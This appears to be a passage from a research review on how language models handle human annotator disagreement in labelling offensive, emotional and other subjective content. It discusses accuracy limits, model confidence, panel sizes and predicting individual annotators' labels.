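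The other two model families, Mixtral and Qwen, show opposite patterns. With the more common label as the baseline, the larger Mixtral gained 28% of the available room for improvement on unanimous tweets but only 1% on tweets with a 3 to 2 split. The larger Qwen lost 3% on unanimous tweets and gained 26% on 3 to 2 tweets. The average gain over all three families is 19% on unanimous tweets and 17% on 3 to 2 tweets. Mixtral's results still fit the view that size helps mainly where people agree, but the combined results for the three families no longer do.

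The limit explains the small gain better than it explains the low scores. On unanimous tweets, Llama 3 70B scores 60% of the way from the score for always picking the more common label to the limit, but on tweets where annotators split 3 to 2, it scores only 31% of the way. None of the 12 models that Lu and colleagues tested without training examples exceeded 60.03% on those split tweets. But Llama 3 8B reached 64.37% after fine-tuning on tweets from all three levels of agreement. That is close to the limit, though the figure comes from roughly 800 test tweets and could be off by about three points. The limit applies only to which label a model picks, so it does not explain why models are so confident about tweets that people disagree on.

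Without an estimate of the best possible score on contested items, we can't tell how much of a model's failure is due to the labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Training on majority labels, on label shares and on each annotator's labels all failed to recover accuracy on these posts, and the paper concludes that the labels were never reliable. This conclusion has some direct support. In 73% of cases where two annotators chose different labels, they had highlighted largely the same words, which suggests that they saw the same evidence but drew the line in different places. Still, the three methods could have failed for another reason they share.

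### Why F1 misleads on contested tweets

Lu and colleagues based their main comparison on F1, but F1 gains on unanimous and contested tweets are on different scales. A program that labels every tweet offensive catches all the offensive ones, and the share of its labels that are correct equals the share *s* of tweets that are offensive, so its F1 is 2*s*/(1 + *s*). Purely because of the mix of labels, the program scores 32 on unanimous tweets, where *s* is 0.19, and 62 on tweets that split annotators 3 to 2, where *s* is 0.45.

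This badly distorts the comparison. Under the fitted Beta curve, the ideal model would have an F1 of about 97 on unanimous tweets, compared with 32 for the program that ignores the text. On tweets split 3 to 2, the ideal model would score only about 60, which is lower than the program's score.

Flagging too many tweets can also raise a model's F1. Suppose the ideal model called a tweet offensive whenever more than 30% of people would, instead of more than 50%. On 3 to 2 tweets, its F1 would rise from 60 to 66 while its accuracy fell from 66% to 59%. Llama 3 70B's F1 of 64.37 and accuracy of 58.03% are close to the ideal model's scores at the 30% threshold. This does not prove that Llama can estimate the true shares, but a threshold set too low could account for most of its shortfall. It would also explain why fine-tuning helped so much, because a model trained on the panel's labels learns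 that panel's threshold.

### How the task moves the labels

Where people draw the line can also depend on how they are asked. Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers, for instance whether a question asks if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether layout matters too. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. Each tweet received three answers per version.

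| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

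When the questions about offensive language and hate speech came in separate rounds, people gave fewer "offensive" labels if that question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that they were tired by then. Agreement between the majority labels from different versions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, since each majority rests on only three people. But chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap in the overall rates, because each rate averages about 9,000 answers.

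A shift of this size matters mostly on contested items. Under the uniform prior, moving every share by seven points would change the true majority on about 13% of 3 to 2 posts but only about 1% of unanimous ones. Even so, a model that perfectly matched people's answers under one layout would lose only about one point of accuracy on 3 to 2 posts labelled under the other, because people are almost evenly divided on the posts whose majority changes.

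Models' labels change more with the design of the task than people's do. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions varied in whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The wording of the definitions and basic instructions stayed the same.

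The fairest comparison leaves out the versions that asked for confidence, because nobody asked the human annotators for theirs. Across the remaining six versions, the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for people across their five versions. For hate speech, the standard deviation was 5.1 points for the models and 2.7 for people. The models therefore varied 1.4 times as much as people for offensive tweets and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, although the two sets of versions were not identical.

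Asking both questions together lowered the share of "offensive" labels by six points among people but raised it by almost three among models. Testing a layout on human annotators therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

Repeating the same prompt does not show how much a model's labels depend on the version of the task. Reiter and colleagues found a median agreement (kappa) of 0.91 when a model repeated the same version, but only 0.76 when the version changed. Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent of the seven models, with agreement between repeated runs as low as 0.19. Model choice had an even larger effect on the hate speech rate, which was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o mini.

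Reiter and colleagues did not test changes in wording, which add further variation. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports an average agreement score for GPT-4o mini of 0.71 when each label came from a single prompt, and about 0.95 when it was a majority vote over ten prompts with equivalent wording. Voting makes the labels more stable but not necessarily more correct.

Given these results, a gain of two or three points under one prompt is weak evidence that larger models capture disagreement better. Changing the task raised some models' scores and lowered others', so another equally reasonable prompt could widen the gap between a small and a large model, or reverse it.

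### How many annotators are enough

The limit on contested items is low because the panels are small, and the table shows the effect of adding annotators. The second column gives the standard error of the measured share, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* annotators, for a post that 60% of people find offensive. The third gives the ideal model's accuracy on posts that split the panel 60 to 40, again with a uniform prior.

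| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Limit on a 60 to 40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 66% |
| 10 | 15 points | 73% |
| 20 | 11 points | 81% |
| 50 | 7 points | 92% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98% |

If three of five annotators find a post offensive, the share of all people who would find it offensive could be almost anything except close to 0% or 100%. When the true share is 60%, a sample needs about 65 annotators to match the majority view 95% of the time, and about 270 when the true share is 55%.

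The majority label from even three coders is a steadier reference than one person's labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared models with the majority of its three coders and with each coder separately. The models' average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher against the majority than against individual coders, even though the texts, instructions and model answers were the same. Scores against a majority label therefore cannot be compared directly with scores against individual annotators.

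The number of annotators a study needs also depends on what it measures. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small language model on Nie and colleagues' data using between three and 100 answers per item. Ten answers gave 91% of the improvement that 100 answers gave in matching label shares, but only 74% of the improvement in identifying which items people dispute. Identifying disputed items took 20 answers to reach 89% and 50 to reach 98%. In an exploratory test on ratings of chatbot safety, the corresponding figures at ten answers were 96% for matching label shares and 83% for identifying disputed items.

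Label errors matter less in training than in testing, because they partly cancel out over many items. For these results, Kohli tested the model against full panels. Small panels give a poor measure of how contested an item is. Disagreement measured from three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement measured from 100, compared with 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found that going beyond about 20 annotators per item made measurements of polarisation only marginally more reliable. Twenty is therefore a sensible minimum for ranking posts by disagreement, but when the split is close, the majority label means little with fewer than 50 annotators.

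### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would give several sizes of one model family closely split posts that at least 50 people had labelled under the same instructions. On a 60 to 40 split, the room above 50% would grow from 16 points to 42, enough to show whether a model fails to improve because it can't or because it has no room to. The test need not require more labels than existing datasets contain. MD-Agreement has 53,765, enough to give 50 to each of more than 1,000 tweets.

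Evaluators should report the limit on agreement beside the score. Inoshita recommends giving the limit as a range, because the estimate depends on the method. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue that readers can't tell whether a score against majority labels is good or poor without knowing the limit, because even a human annotator would not match those labels perfectly.

An alternative test replaces one randomly chosen human answer per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Across 20 datasets of varying subjectivity, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The test shows whether a model can stand in for a typical annotator, but not how far the model is from the best possible score.

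Panels of 50 could show whether the labels or the models limit accuracy on close splits. If the labels are the obstacle, larger models should be clearly more accurate than smaller ones on these items, as they are on unanimous tweets. If the larger models stay near 58%, well below the 92% limit, the problem is in the models.

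## Whether larger models can tell which items people dispute

A platform that wants human moderators to handle disputed posts needs a way to find those posts. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes another use for predicting disagreement, which is to let researchers pay for many annotators on the items that divide people and only a few on the rest. Most studies test the signal that is easiest to collect, a model's confidence in its own answer, which is different from a prediction that people will agree on that answer.

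### Confidence and predicted disagreement

Suppose that 100 people judge a post and 60 of them call it offensive. If a model initially treats every possible share of "offensive" answers as equally likely, this result should make it about 98% sure that most of the population would call the post offensive. It should also predict that about 40% of people would disagree. Treating the 98% as a sign that the post is clear-cut would overlook that minority. With 1,000 answers split the same way, the model's confidence should rise to almost 100%, but it should still predict that about 40% would disagree.

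A model's prediction can also be uncertain for a post that hardly anyone disputes. A model that hasn't learned that "soy" can be an insult might be uncertain about the tweet about the mayor of Minneapolis, which four of five annotators found offensive. Larger models have learned more, so gaps like this should cause less uncertainty, and the uncertainty that remains could be a better guide to human disagreement. But if a larger model's predictions also become more confident on contested posts, its uncertainty becomes a weaker guide.

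### Confidence on offensive tweets

Lu and colleagues measured confidence for 11 of their 12 models on the MD-Agreement tweets. They asked each model about each tweet once at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1 (a higher temperature makes answers more random) and used the share of "offensive" answers as its confidence. The table gives the average squared difference between that share and the annotators' share, the measure used earlier for GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models. The last row gives the result for a program that always predicts an even split.

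| | All tweets | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.180 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.224 | 0.236 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| Always 50% | 0.135 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

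From Llama 3 8B to 70B, the error falls by 43% on unanimous tweets but by only 8% on tweets that split annotators 3 to 2. Accuracy on the split tweets also improved little because it had little room to improve, but the error could have fallen further, since always answering one half would bring it down to 0.01. Over all the tweets, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.131) had a lower error than always answering one half.

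A model can lower its squared error either by choosing the majority label more often or by varying its answers where people disagree. Accuracy helps to separate the two. On unanimous tweets, a model that never varied its answers would have an error equal to its rate of wrong labels, which is 0.144 for Llama 8B and 0.086 for 70B. Both models' actual errors are only about 0.01 lower, so almost all of the 70B model's improvement on these tweets comes from choosing the correct label more often.

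On tweets that split annotators 3 to 2, a model that always gave the same answer to a given tweet would be off by 0.4 when it matched the majority and by 0.6 when it didn't. At the two Llama models' levels of accuracy, that gives errors of 0.250 and 0.244. Matching the majority more often explains about a third of the actual drop in error from 0.225 to 0.207. The rest suggests that the 70B model varied its answers more on these tweets, or varied them on tweets where doing so reduced the error more. This is a small sign that it detected that some of them were contested, but the same calculation shows no such gain for the larger Qwen or Mixtral model.

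Five samples give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence, and low temperatures make its answers more consistent. If a model's probability of "offensive" were 60%, this procedure would record 75% on average. On a tweet that 60% of annotators called offensive, the model's expected squared error would then be about 0.056 instead of zero. Llama 70B's error is nearly four times that, so the method cannot account for most of it.

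Lu and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the tweets rank by the model's share of "offensive" answers with how they rank by the human share. For Llama 70B it is 0.76 on unanimous tweets and 0.24 on 3 to 2 tweets, and for the 8B model it is 0.65 and 0.17. They interpret the drop as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but it is partly an artefact. Human shares in the 3 to 2 group are all either 40% or 60%, so the correlation measures how well the model predicts which side won by one vote, and that is often a matter of chance. Under the uniform prior used earlier for the limit on accuracy, even a model that gave the exact population share for every tweet would reach only 0.37. A model that answered "offensive" exactly as often as people do, sampled five times per tweet, would reach about 0.25.

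Comparing groups is a more useful test of whether a model recognises disputed tweets, because all the tweets within a group are equally disputed and these correlations therefore can't show it. Lu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well a model's five answers to the same tweet agreed. Agreement fell as human disagreement rose, so the answers do carry some information about which tweets people dispute. But kappa stayed above 0.75 even on tweets where people split 3 to 2, whereas a model that reproduced that 60 to 40 split would have a kappa close to zero.

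Other measures of model uncertainty also track human disagreement, though inconsistently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) used token probabilities on BABE, a set of news sentences labelled for bias. For two of three models, including Sonnet 5, human agreement rose as the model concentrated its probability on fewer labels. For Qwen3 32B, the relationship was weaker and agreement did not rise steadily. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measured how often models changed their answers when the prompt changed. Most models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's 20B open model, changed their answers more often on texts that divided the human coders, but Mistral 7B changed them less often. These results suggest that even fairly small models' uncertainty can carry some information about human disagreement.

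### Labels that no annotator chose

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and two of Llama (1B and 8B) on four moderation datasets:

- 627 tweets rated for hate speech;
- 2,094 YouTube comments rated for how unacceptable they are;
- 4,554 messages from Wikipedia discussion pages and the Civil Comments collection, rated for offensiveness;
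- 39,461 posts rated for violence.

All four use scales of four or five points. Lai and colleagues compared each model's probability for every point on the scale with the annotators' ratings. They call a model's label a ghost prediction if no annotator chose it.

Lai and colleagues report that the models' uncertainty rises with disagreement among annotators, and that the smaller models are more confident overall. However, the larger models are more confident in their ghost predictions, which fall outside the range of human opinion. The smaller models make more ghost predictions on most of the datasets, with the hate speech tweets as the main exception. Lai and colleagues suggest that models learn the norms of the majority culture more firmly from larger training corpora, though they did not test this explanation.

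The confidence result depends on how one reads their score. If an annotator chose label *y* on a scale with *K* points, the score is

[(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the other labels] / *K*

If an annotator chose 2 on a five-point scale, a model that gives 90% to 4 and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.35, while a model that gives every point 20% scores 0.16. A confident mismatch therefore scores higher than an uncertain one, but the paper also describes higher scores as a sign of more uncertainty. These interpretations conflict on ghost predictions, where every annotator disagrees with the model.

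The number of annotators matters too. Ghost predictions were rarest on the offensiveness messages, where the link between the score and human disagreement was also strongest. Those messages had about 32 annotators each, who together used 92% of the points on the scale, leaving few labels that nobody had chosen. The other datasets had about six annotators per item, who used 35% to 58% of the points.

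Two pairs of models between 1B and 8B provide very little evidence about the effect of size. The range ends where the comparisons by Lu and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues begin, and the two Llama models come from different releases. A trend from 1B to 8B could easily stop or reverse before 70B.

### Emotions

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers vary more on texts whose emotion people disagree about. They selected 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five annotators, so that annotators fully agreed on a quarter of the comments and had no agreement on another quarter. Four models picked from 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"), answering 40 times per comment at four temperatures. The researchers correlated the entropy of each model's answers with that of the annotators' answers.

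| Model | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on emotion labels | 0.471 |

The two closed models did no better than the two open 8B models, and a much smaller model trained on the task did about twice as well. GPT-5.4 mini led at temperature 0 (0.216, against 0.161 for Llama and 0.114 for Qwen), but all four models scored between 0.20 and 0.21 at temperature 1. Testing only at temperature 0 might have wrongly suggested that GPT-5.4 mini had an ability the others lacked.

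Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires fine-tuning, not scale. Their evidence for fine-tuning is good, although some of the 2,000 comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data. Their evidence about scale is weak, because the closed models' sizes are unknown and the study includes no open model above 8B parameters.

The low correlations also have causes other than the models. Three to five people give only a rough measure of disagreement, and Kohli's correlation of 0.44 between panels of three and panels of 100 suggests that RoBERTa's 0.47 may be close to the best possible here. The prompt also let models list several emotions per comment, so a model that lists both joy and surprise gets a higher entropy even if it gives the same answer all 40 times.

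### Everyday inferences

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected more answers per item in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. For each of 210 items, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another. In one item, a girl looks pale and her father reads her a story. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered each item 30 times.

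The models' answers almost always varied less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every item. On a sample of 30 items, a new group of people varied about as much as the original group, so the human spread was not due to chance. Raising the temperature did not solve the models' lack of variety, because they often produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's.

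The models also rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, although such ratings would have been a useful warning of disagreement. People disagreed most about events of medium likelihood, and they never collectively agreed that an item was about 50% likely.

The length of a model's reasoning was more informative. For Gemini 3, it correlated at 0.50 with the spread of human ratings, and for most of the other models the correlation was at least 0.30. People's own response times correlated with the spread at 0.31. Davidson found a similar link between reasoning length and human decision time. So even when a model gives nearly the same rating 30 times, the length of its reasoning can help predict whether people will disagree. Kamath and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so it is unknown whether reasoning length predicts disagreement better in larger models.

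### Images

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares image classifiers, rather than language models, by size. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight classifiers from three families on two tasks: naming the expression on a face (3,572 test images, with up to ten human votes each) and recognising objects and animals (10,000 test images, with about 51 votes each). The table gives the correlation between the entropy of a classifier's prediction and the entropy of the human votes.

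| Family, smallest model first | Objects and animals | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 18, 34, 50 | 0.275, 0.235, 0.241 | 0.474, 0.450, 0.421 |
| EfficientNet B0, B1, B2 | 0.344, 0.346, 0.327 | 0.442, 0.554, 0.416 |
| MobileNetV3 Small, Large | 0.346, 0.347 | 0.491, 0.453 |

Singh and Pakrashi found that larger image classifiers did not track human disagreement any better than smaller ones. On facial expressions, the more subjective task, the largest model in every family had the lowest correlation with human disagreement. But the largest model in each family had only about twice as many parameters as the smallest, and all of them were far smaller than language models. They were also trained on a single label per image, so their training data did not show which images people disagreed about.

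On 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces, people disagreed but all eight classifiers gave the same answer. The object figure overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 counted as disagreement, and most of the classifiers were wrong on only eight of those 5,044 images. The faces are a better test. The classifiers were unanimous on 81% of the faces that people agreed about and 46% of those they disputed, so disagreement among the classifiers helped somewhat to identify disputed faces but missed almost half of them.

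### Disagreement among several models

If one model's answers are too uniform, a group of models might show more of the variation in human answers. Lu and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed fairly well on tweets that annotators labeled unanimously, with a kappa generally above 0.6. On tweets where annotators split 3 to 2, many pairs fell below 0.4, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 reached only 0.28. This fits the finding in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models disagree most on the items people disagree on most.

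*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that models from different companies differed much more than models from the same company, which suggests that several sizes of one model would make a poor panel. Telling one model to imitate particular experts, using their writing and dissertations, hardly varied its answers. When three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances, their majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. That shows their disagreement can help find items that are hard to label, though these may not be the items that divide people.

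Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put a number on the value of such a panel. They had 32 models each label 1,000 items from each of three question sets collected by Nie and colleagues, where every item has 100 human answers. If a share *h<sub>k</sub>* of people chose label *k*, the label shares from *m* people picked at random have an expected squared error of

(1 − Σ *h<sub>k</sub>*²) / *m*

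For an item that people split 60 to 40, the average squared error is 0.48 with one person and 0.096 with five. Li and colleagues calculated the panel's squared error and found how many people would have the same error on average. The panel of 32 models was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three question sets. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since the projected limits are 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. The models tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, so averaging their answers doesn't remove those mistakes.

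The result was worse on online comments, which are closer to offensive language. A different panel of 32 models labelled 1,000 comments as toxic or not, and predicted how people would split only as accurately as a sample of 1.5 people. Li and colleagues had drawn equal numbers of comments from five bands of toxicity. If the share of people calling a comment toxic were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a program that always predicted an even split would be as accurate as a sample of two people, and so more accurate than the panel.

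Replacing some of the strongest models in a panel with weaker ones can also improve it. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them, swapping out models ranked between first and sixth for accuracy for models ranked between 15th and 32nd. In all eight cases they tried, the right replacements made the panel's majority label more accurate and brought its label shares closer to the human ones. The strongest models were largely redundant because their errors overlapped.

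These figures measure how well a panel recovers label shares, not how well it ranks items by disagreement. But a panel equivalent to two or three people is unlikely to rank items well, because three human annotators do so poorly.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis, gives another reason for caution. It combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions. Hardy found no evidence that models agreed less with human scores on questions where human scorers disagreed more with each other. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for models.

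With only ten questions, the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate relationship. The two findings can both be true, because Hardy compared whole questions while the other studies compared individual texts. For example, models might do badly on a question because of children's spelling and still differ most over the answers that divide human scorers. Hardy also tested whether larger models match human scores better, which is a separate question from whether they recognise disputes. They agreed slightly better with the scores after controlling for the study, model and training method, but the simplest analysis gave the opposite sign.

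### Testing recognition directly

According to *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026), most research that uses human disagreement still aims to predict labels better, and little of it tries to make models represent the disagreement itself. The best evidence on model size so far is the variance correlation that Ni and colleagues calculated from stated shares. It rose with size in 22 of 30 settings, but the models came from a mixture of families.

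A better test would use four or five model sizes from one family and ask each model separately for its label, its confidence that most people would choose that label, and an estimate of the share of people who would disagree. The items should range from clear-cut to evenly split and have at least 20 annotators each. Researchers could divide those annotators into two panels and measure how well one panel's disagreement predicts the other's, which would show how high a score models could realistically reach. They should also compare the models with a simple rule, such as flagging the longest texts, since length was the only text feature that significantly predicted human disagreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

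If larger models estimate the share of dissenters more accurately but stay highly confident in their labels on all items, they can recognise disputes, and platforms that rely on confidence are using the wrong signal. If neither the estimates nor the confidence scores improve with size, a larger model will not help a platform decide which posts to send to a person. Lai and colleagues used 4,554 messages with about 32 annotators each to study models of up to 8B parameters, and the same data would be enough to run this test on larger ones.

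## Whether models can reproduce who disagrees with whom

A prediction can match the overall split in labels on a post and still be wrong about who chose which label. Suppose two groups of equal size read the same post, and 90% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 call it offensive. The overall share is then 60%. The table compares three models that predict a share for each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Gap, overall | Gap, average of the two groups |
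|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 30% | 60% | | |
| Model D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model E | 30% | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model F | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Models D and E both match the total, but model D misses the disagreement between the groups and model E reverses the groups. Model F has the worst overall figure but is by far the most accurate about who objects. The difference matters when the audience changes. On a forum where 80% of readers belong to group 1, 78% of readers would find the post offensive. Model F would predict 70%, model D still 60%, and model E 42%.

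Group membership explains only part of the disagreement. The variance of all the answers is 0.24, of which 0.15 is the average variance within the two groups and 0.09 comes from the difference between them. Someone who knows only the total can be right 60% of the time by guessing "offensive" for everybody. If they also know each reader's group, they can be right 80% of the time by guessing "offensive" for group 1 and "not offensive" for group 2. Doing better requires knowing something about the individual reader.

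### What models know about groups

Hu and colleagues tested predictions for groups in a separate part of SimBench. That part has 6,343 test cases from five large survey programmes, each pairing a question with a group defined by one trait, such as people aged 30 to 49. They compared each model's score for the group with its score for the general population on the same question.

All five model configurations scored lower on groups. The drop ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped by 3.13 points. Averaged by trait, the drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are (9.91 points), followed by political views (4.97), religious affiliation (4.83) and income or social standing (4.51). It was small for age (1.50) and gender (1.24).

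Hu and colleagues chose questions on which the groups differed most, so they regard these losses as a likely upper limit. A model would lose points on such questions if it ignored the group and repeated its general prediction, as model D does, or if it exaggerated the differences between religious people and everyone else. The comparison includes only models that were among the strongest on the benchmark, so it provides no evidence about the effect of size.

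These were survey questions. For offensive language, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) combined three datasets on offensiveness and two on hate speech, with 219,359 annotations in total. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the same texts with no information about the annotators, so the study measures whose judgement a model's default answers resemble. The study averaged each text's ratings within each demographic group and correlated these averages with the model's ratings.

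Only one difference held in all five datasets, which was that both models matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The figures for GPT-4o mini are:

| Dataset | Correlation with Black annotators | Correlation with White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
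| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Some of this gap may come from small samples. Black annotators make up only 4% to 13% of the last four datasets, so their average rating for a text often comes from very few people. A noisy average lowers the correlation even if a model fits both groups equally well. But Black annotators make up about a third of the first dataset, and the gap there is still 0.08. Differences between men and women were inconsistent, with women's ratings closer to the models' in four datasets and men's in the fifth.

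Alipour and colleagues then examined what predicts whether a model and an annotator choose exactly the same label. A regression on gender, ethnicity and dataset explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.015 (0 means no improvement on guessing from the overall rate). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added four things:

- the difficulty of the text, measured by how evenly the annotators' labels were spread;
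- the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how high their rating ranked among the ratings of the same text;
- how closely the annotator agreed with others of the same gender or ethnicity;
- the annotator's own label, as a control for the models' tendency to call texts offensive.

The coefficients imply that a text two standard deviations more difficult has 83% lower odds of a match. The odds are only 11% lower for a Black annotator than for a White one.

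The effect of difficulty is partly arithmetic, because a model gives each text only one label. If five annotators split 3 to 2 on a text, the model can match at most three of them, regardless of what it has learned about people. The regression therefore shows that demographics explain little about which annotators a model matches. It does not show whether a model could, when prompted, predict how particular groups would answer, because Alipour and colleagues did not try prompts that described the annotators.

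### Learning a person's habits

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, described the annotators and also trained a model on their answers. They combined five datasets in which people had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The datasets contain 147,297 annotations of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people in the United States. For the offensiveness data, 262 people each rated about 50 comments.

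They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave to a particular text. The model received one of four inputs:

1. the text alone;
2. the text with the person's age, gender, race and education;
3. the text with an arbitrary number that identified the person;
4. the text with both.

When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training, the demographic description improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the description to the number brought no substantial further gain. When the annotators were new, neither the description nor the number helped noticeably. A number can't help predict the labels of an annotator who wasn't in the training data, but a description should still help somewhat if the model has learned how, for example, age relates to offence.

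The model appears to have used the descriptions to identify individual annotators. They improved predictions a lot for annotators with a unique combination of traits, but did not consistently improve them for people who shared their profile with many others. In the offensiveness data, for example, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, so their profile could not identify any one of them.

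Orlikowski and colleagues split the texts at the median level of disagreement and compared predicted and actual rating distributions. Adding each rater's identifying number clearly reduced the error on the more contested half and changed it much less on the other half. With these numbers, the model did almost as well on contested texts as on the rest in every task except offensiveness.

A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B produced the same pattern. But Fleisig and colleagues, whose work on outnumbered annotators was discussed at the start of this report, found the opposite on their data. Demographic information improved their predictions, while annotators' identifying numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the datasets or model designs may explain the conflict. The annotator descriptions also covered only four traits, leaving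 out the political views and racist beliefs that *Annotators with Attitudes* linked to ratings.

The study compared model sizes only among assistants without fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, adding the demographic description usually made no difference or slightly lowered the score, though it raised F1 on politeness by about three points. For the 70B version, which the researchers compressed so they could run it, the description helped slightly on intimacy, politeness and sentiment and hurt slightly on safety and offensiveness. The description thus had a slightly stronger effect on the larger model, but did not help it more reliably.

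### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The most direct comparison of methods comes from the LeWiDi-2025 competition described earlier, in which one task was to predict label shares and the other was to predict individual annotators. It had four datasets, none of them on offensive language:

- about 7,000 replies in conversations, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6 by 872 people;
- about 18,800 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, labelled ironic or not by 506 people;
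- 500 pairs of questions, rated by four people from −5 to 5 for whether they paraphrase each other;
- 500 pairs of sentences, for which the same number of annotators judged whether one follows from the other.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table shows the errors of the three highest-ranked teams in predicting each person's responses. Error is the share of wrong labels for irony and inference, and the average distance from the person's rating, as a fraction of the scale, for sarcasm and paraphrase.

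| Team and model | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL, Gemma 3 12B | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa, GPT-4o | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter, BERT | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Always the most common label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

A 12B model won overall. BERT, a type of model from 2018 with well under 1B parameters, was clearly the best on the two datasets with only four annotators, each of whom had labelled hundreds of items. The team that had Qwen3 32B make ten predictions and keep the best-graded one ranked below all three. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the best systems all used information about the annotators.

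The irony column shows that individual annotators remain hard to predict. Always choosing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time. All the test annotators also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well any system predicts labels from annotators it had not seen.

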